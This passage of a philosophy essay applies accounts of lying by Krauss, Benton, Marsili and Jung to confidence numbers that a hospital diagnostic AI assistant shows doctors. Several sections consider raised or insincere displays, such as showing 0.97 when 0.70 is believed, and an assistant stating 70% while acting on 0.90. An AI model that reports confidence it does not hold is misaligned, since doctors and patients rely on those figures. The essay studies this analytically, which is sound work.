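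The doctor's starting estimate also matters. By the assistant's estimate, a doctor who starts anywhere above 0.70 loses accuracy by moving to 0.70, while a doctor who starts below it gains. For a doctor who starts at 0.50, the move cuts the expected error from 0.25 to 0.13. So even with the assistant as the speaker, the same sentence could be a lie to one doctor and not to another. By the designer's estimate, no doctor loses accuracy by moving to 0.70.

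The designer's degree of belief seems the right one to use for a number that hospital software prints beside a diagnosis. The designer chose the number and has the evidence for it, and a doctor who felt deceived could complain to the designer.

The assistant's belief is harder to set aside when the assistant writes "I'm 70% sure" in its own reply. But Krauss's assumption about rational speakers limits how often this can be a lie. Suppose the assistant writes 70% because it has access to the hospital's records and accepts them. If it now expects 0.70 to be more accurate than 0.90, then it believes 0.70, or should if it is rational. The case is more troubling if the assistant writes 70% only because its instructions or training require it, while its other decisions still rely on 0.90.

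### The overconfident hearer, and raised displays

Krauss discusses an apparent counterexample to the rule. A speaker is 60% sure that a claim is true. The speaker knows that the hearer is 90% sure of it, has good evidence, and won't fall much below 60% whatever anyone says. To help the hearer, the speaker says the claim is false, and the hearer's confidence drops to about 60%. By the speaker's estimate, the hearer's expected error has fallen from 0.33 to 0.24. Under Krauss's rule this isn't a lie, although the speaker has asserted something they think is probably false.

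Krauss replies that the speaker isn't trying to deceive the hearer, and most philosophers who write about lying think a liar must be trying to deceive. But Krauss wants a rule that doesn't require an intent to deceive, so Krauss also gives a second reply. If the case still seems like a lie, Krauss thinks the rule's mistake is worth accepting because the rule explains why liars are to blame.

A designer who raises a number for the user's benefit is doing the same thing in the opposite direction. The better assistant is right 70% of the time when its estimate is 0.70. If its designer shows 0.86 instead, and doctors discount what they see and settle on 0.70, a doctor who started at 0.50 ends up with the most accurate belief available. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, the "altruistic lie", in which a speaker tells a distrustful hearer something untrue so that the hearer will believe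 the truth. Under the traditional definition this isn't a lie, because the speaker doesn't want the hearer to believe the statement. Philosophers who don't require an intention to deceive could still call it one.

But newcomers seem to take a figure like 0.86 roughly at face value. A doctor who moves from 0.50 to 0.86 goes from 20 points too low to 16 points too high. Her expected error falls from 0.25 to 0.236, so the display does not meet Krauss's condition for a lie, even though it has fooled her. If she starts at 0.60, her error rises from 0.22 to 0.236, and the display meets the condition.

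The rule is too generous here because it compares the doctor's new belief with her old one. Showing her the accurate number, 0.70, would have reduced her error further, to 0.21. A designer who has an accurate number should have to choose a display that works better than showing that number, and a raised number can't do that if doctors take it at face value.

Krauss's rule also applies only to what is asserted, and under the label "Model confidence: 86%" the assertion is about the model. A doctor who believes it ends up with a less accurate belief about the model's estimate, no matter how much her belief about the patient improves. With that label, the raised display can be a lie even when it helps, and so can the old assistant's corrected 0.70.

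### Objections to the rule

Benton's *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (2018) raises three objections. Suppose a speaker is certain that it is raining but says that it isn't, to someone who is already certain that it isn't. This is clearly a lie, but the rule doesn't count it as one because the hearer can't become any less accurate. If the hearer were only 90% sure that it isn't raining, the statement could make them less accurate, so the rule would allow it to be a lie, even though the speaker's belief and words are the same.

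The corrected display has the same problem if the assistant is the speaker. A doctor who already thinks the answer is 70% likely to be right isn't harmed by seeing 70%, while a doctor who thinks it is 71% likely is harmed very slightly. It would be odd if this meant the assistant had lied to the second doctor but not the first.

In Benton's third case, two honest people are each 80% sure of something, and one says it flatly, which makes the other a little surer. By the speaker's own estimate, the hearer has become less accurate, so Krauss's explanation of blame applies to someone who is trying to tell the truth. Krauss offers the rule only as a necessary condition for lying, so it doesn't follow that this speaker lied. Still, the result is troubling when applied to chatbots. An assistant that is 80% sure and writes "It's pneumonia" might move a doctor from 0.80 to 0.90, and by the assistant's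 own estimate her expected squared error would rise from 0.16 to 0.17. Perhaps an assistant that leaves out its doubts deserves some criticism, but not the kind we give a liar.

Benton notes that Marsili's definition gets all three cases right. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili argues that a definition of lying should first match ordinary judgments. Krauss wants a definition to explain what is wrong with lying, but a definition that misses some lies can't explain what is wrong with all of them. Marsili also says that people have no firm opinion about whether the speaker who is 51% sure is lying, so the case can't be used to decide between the two rules.

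Marsili keeps part of Krauss's idea. On Marsili's account, lies are wrong because they break a norm of sincerity, and the breach is worse the further the speaker's belief is from the assertion. Most lies are also wrong because they are attempts to deceive, and the expected damage to the hearer is a reasonable measure of how wrong they are in that respect.

This division suits confidence displays better than either rule alone. If the designer is the speaker, showing the corrected 0.70 is sincere and should make the doctor's belief more accurate, so neither complaint applies. Both apply to the raised 0.97, because the designer doesn't believe it and a doctor who moves from 0.80 to 0.97 goes from 10 points too high to 27. Showing a raised number that doctors reliably discount is still insincere, but the designer doesn't expect it to do any damage.

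### Measuring lies by degree

In *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference paper, Jung proposes treating lying as a matter of degree. Belief comes in degrees, and so does assertion, since "I swear" strengthens a claim and "I think" weakens it. Jung defines the degree of a lie as the difference between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief. He also objects that Krauss's rule leaves out bald-faced lies, which fool nobody. In an example of Carson's that Viebahn retells, a witness under threat denies seeing a murder although he knows that the investigator has him on video. The denial doesn't make the investigator's belief any worse, but most philosophers in the debate call it a lie.

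A displayed percentage is an easy case for this measure, if we take the percentage itself as the strength of the assertion. The degree of the lie is then the gap between the displayed number and the speaker's belief, whichever is larger:

| Displayed number | If the speaker is the assistant, at 0.90 | If the speaker is the designer, at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

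The assistant's column is 1 minus the faithfulness score. By this measure, the honest correction is almost three times as much of a lie as the number raised to influence doctors. If we instead subtract the belief from the assertion and keep the sign, the correction scores −0.20, which would be a negative amount of lying.

The designer's column matches what most people would say about the corrected and raised numbers, but it also gives a degree of lying of 0.20 to a designer who passes on the assistant's 0.90 unchanged. That is fair if the designer presents the 0.90 as the chance that the patient has pneumonia. If the designer labels it as the assistant's estimate, the assertion is about the assistant and the designer fully believes it, so the degree of lying is zero.
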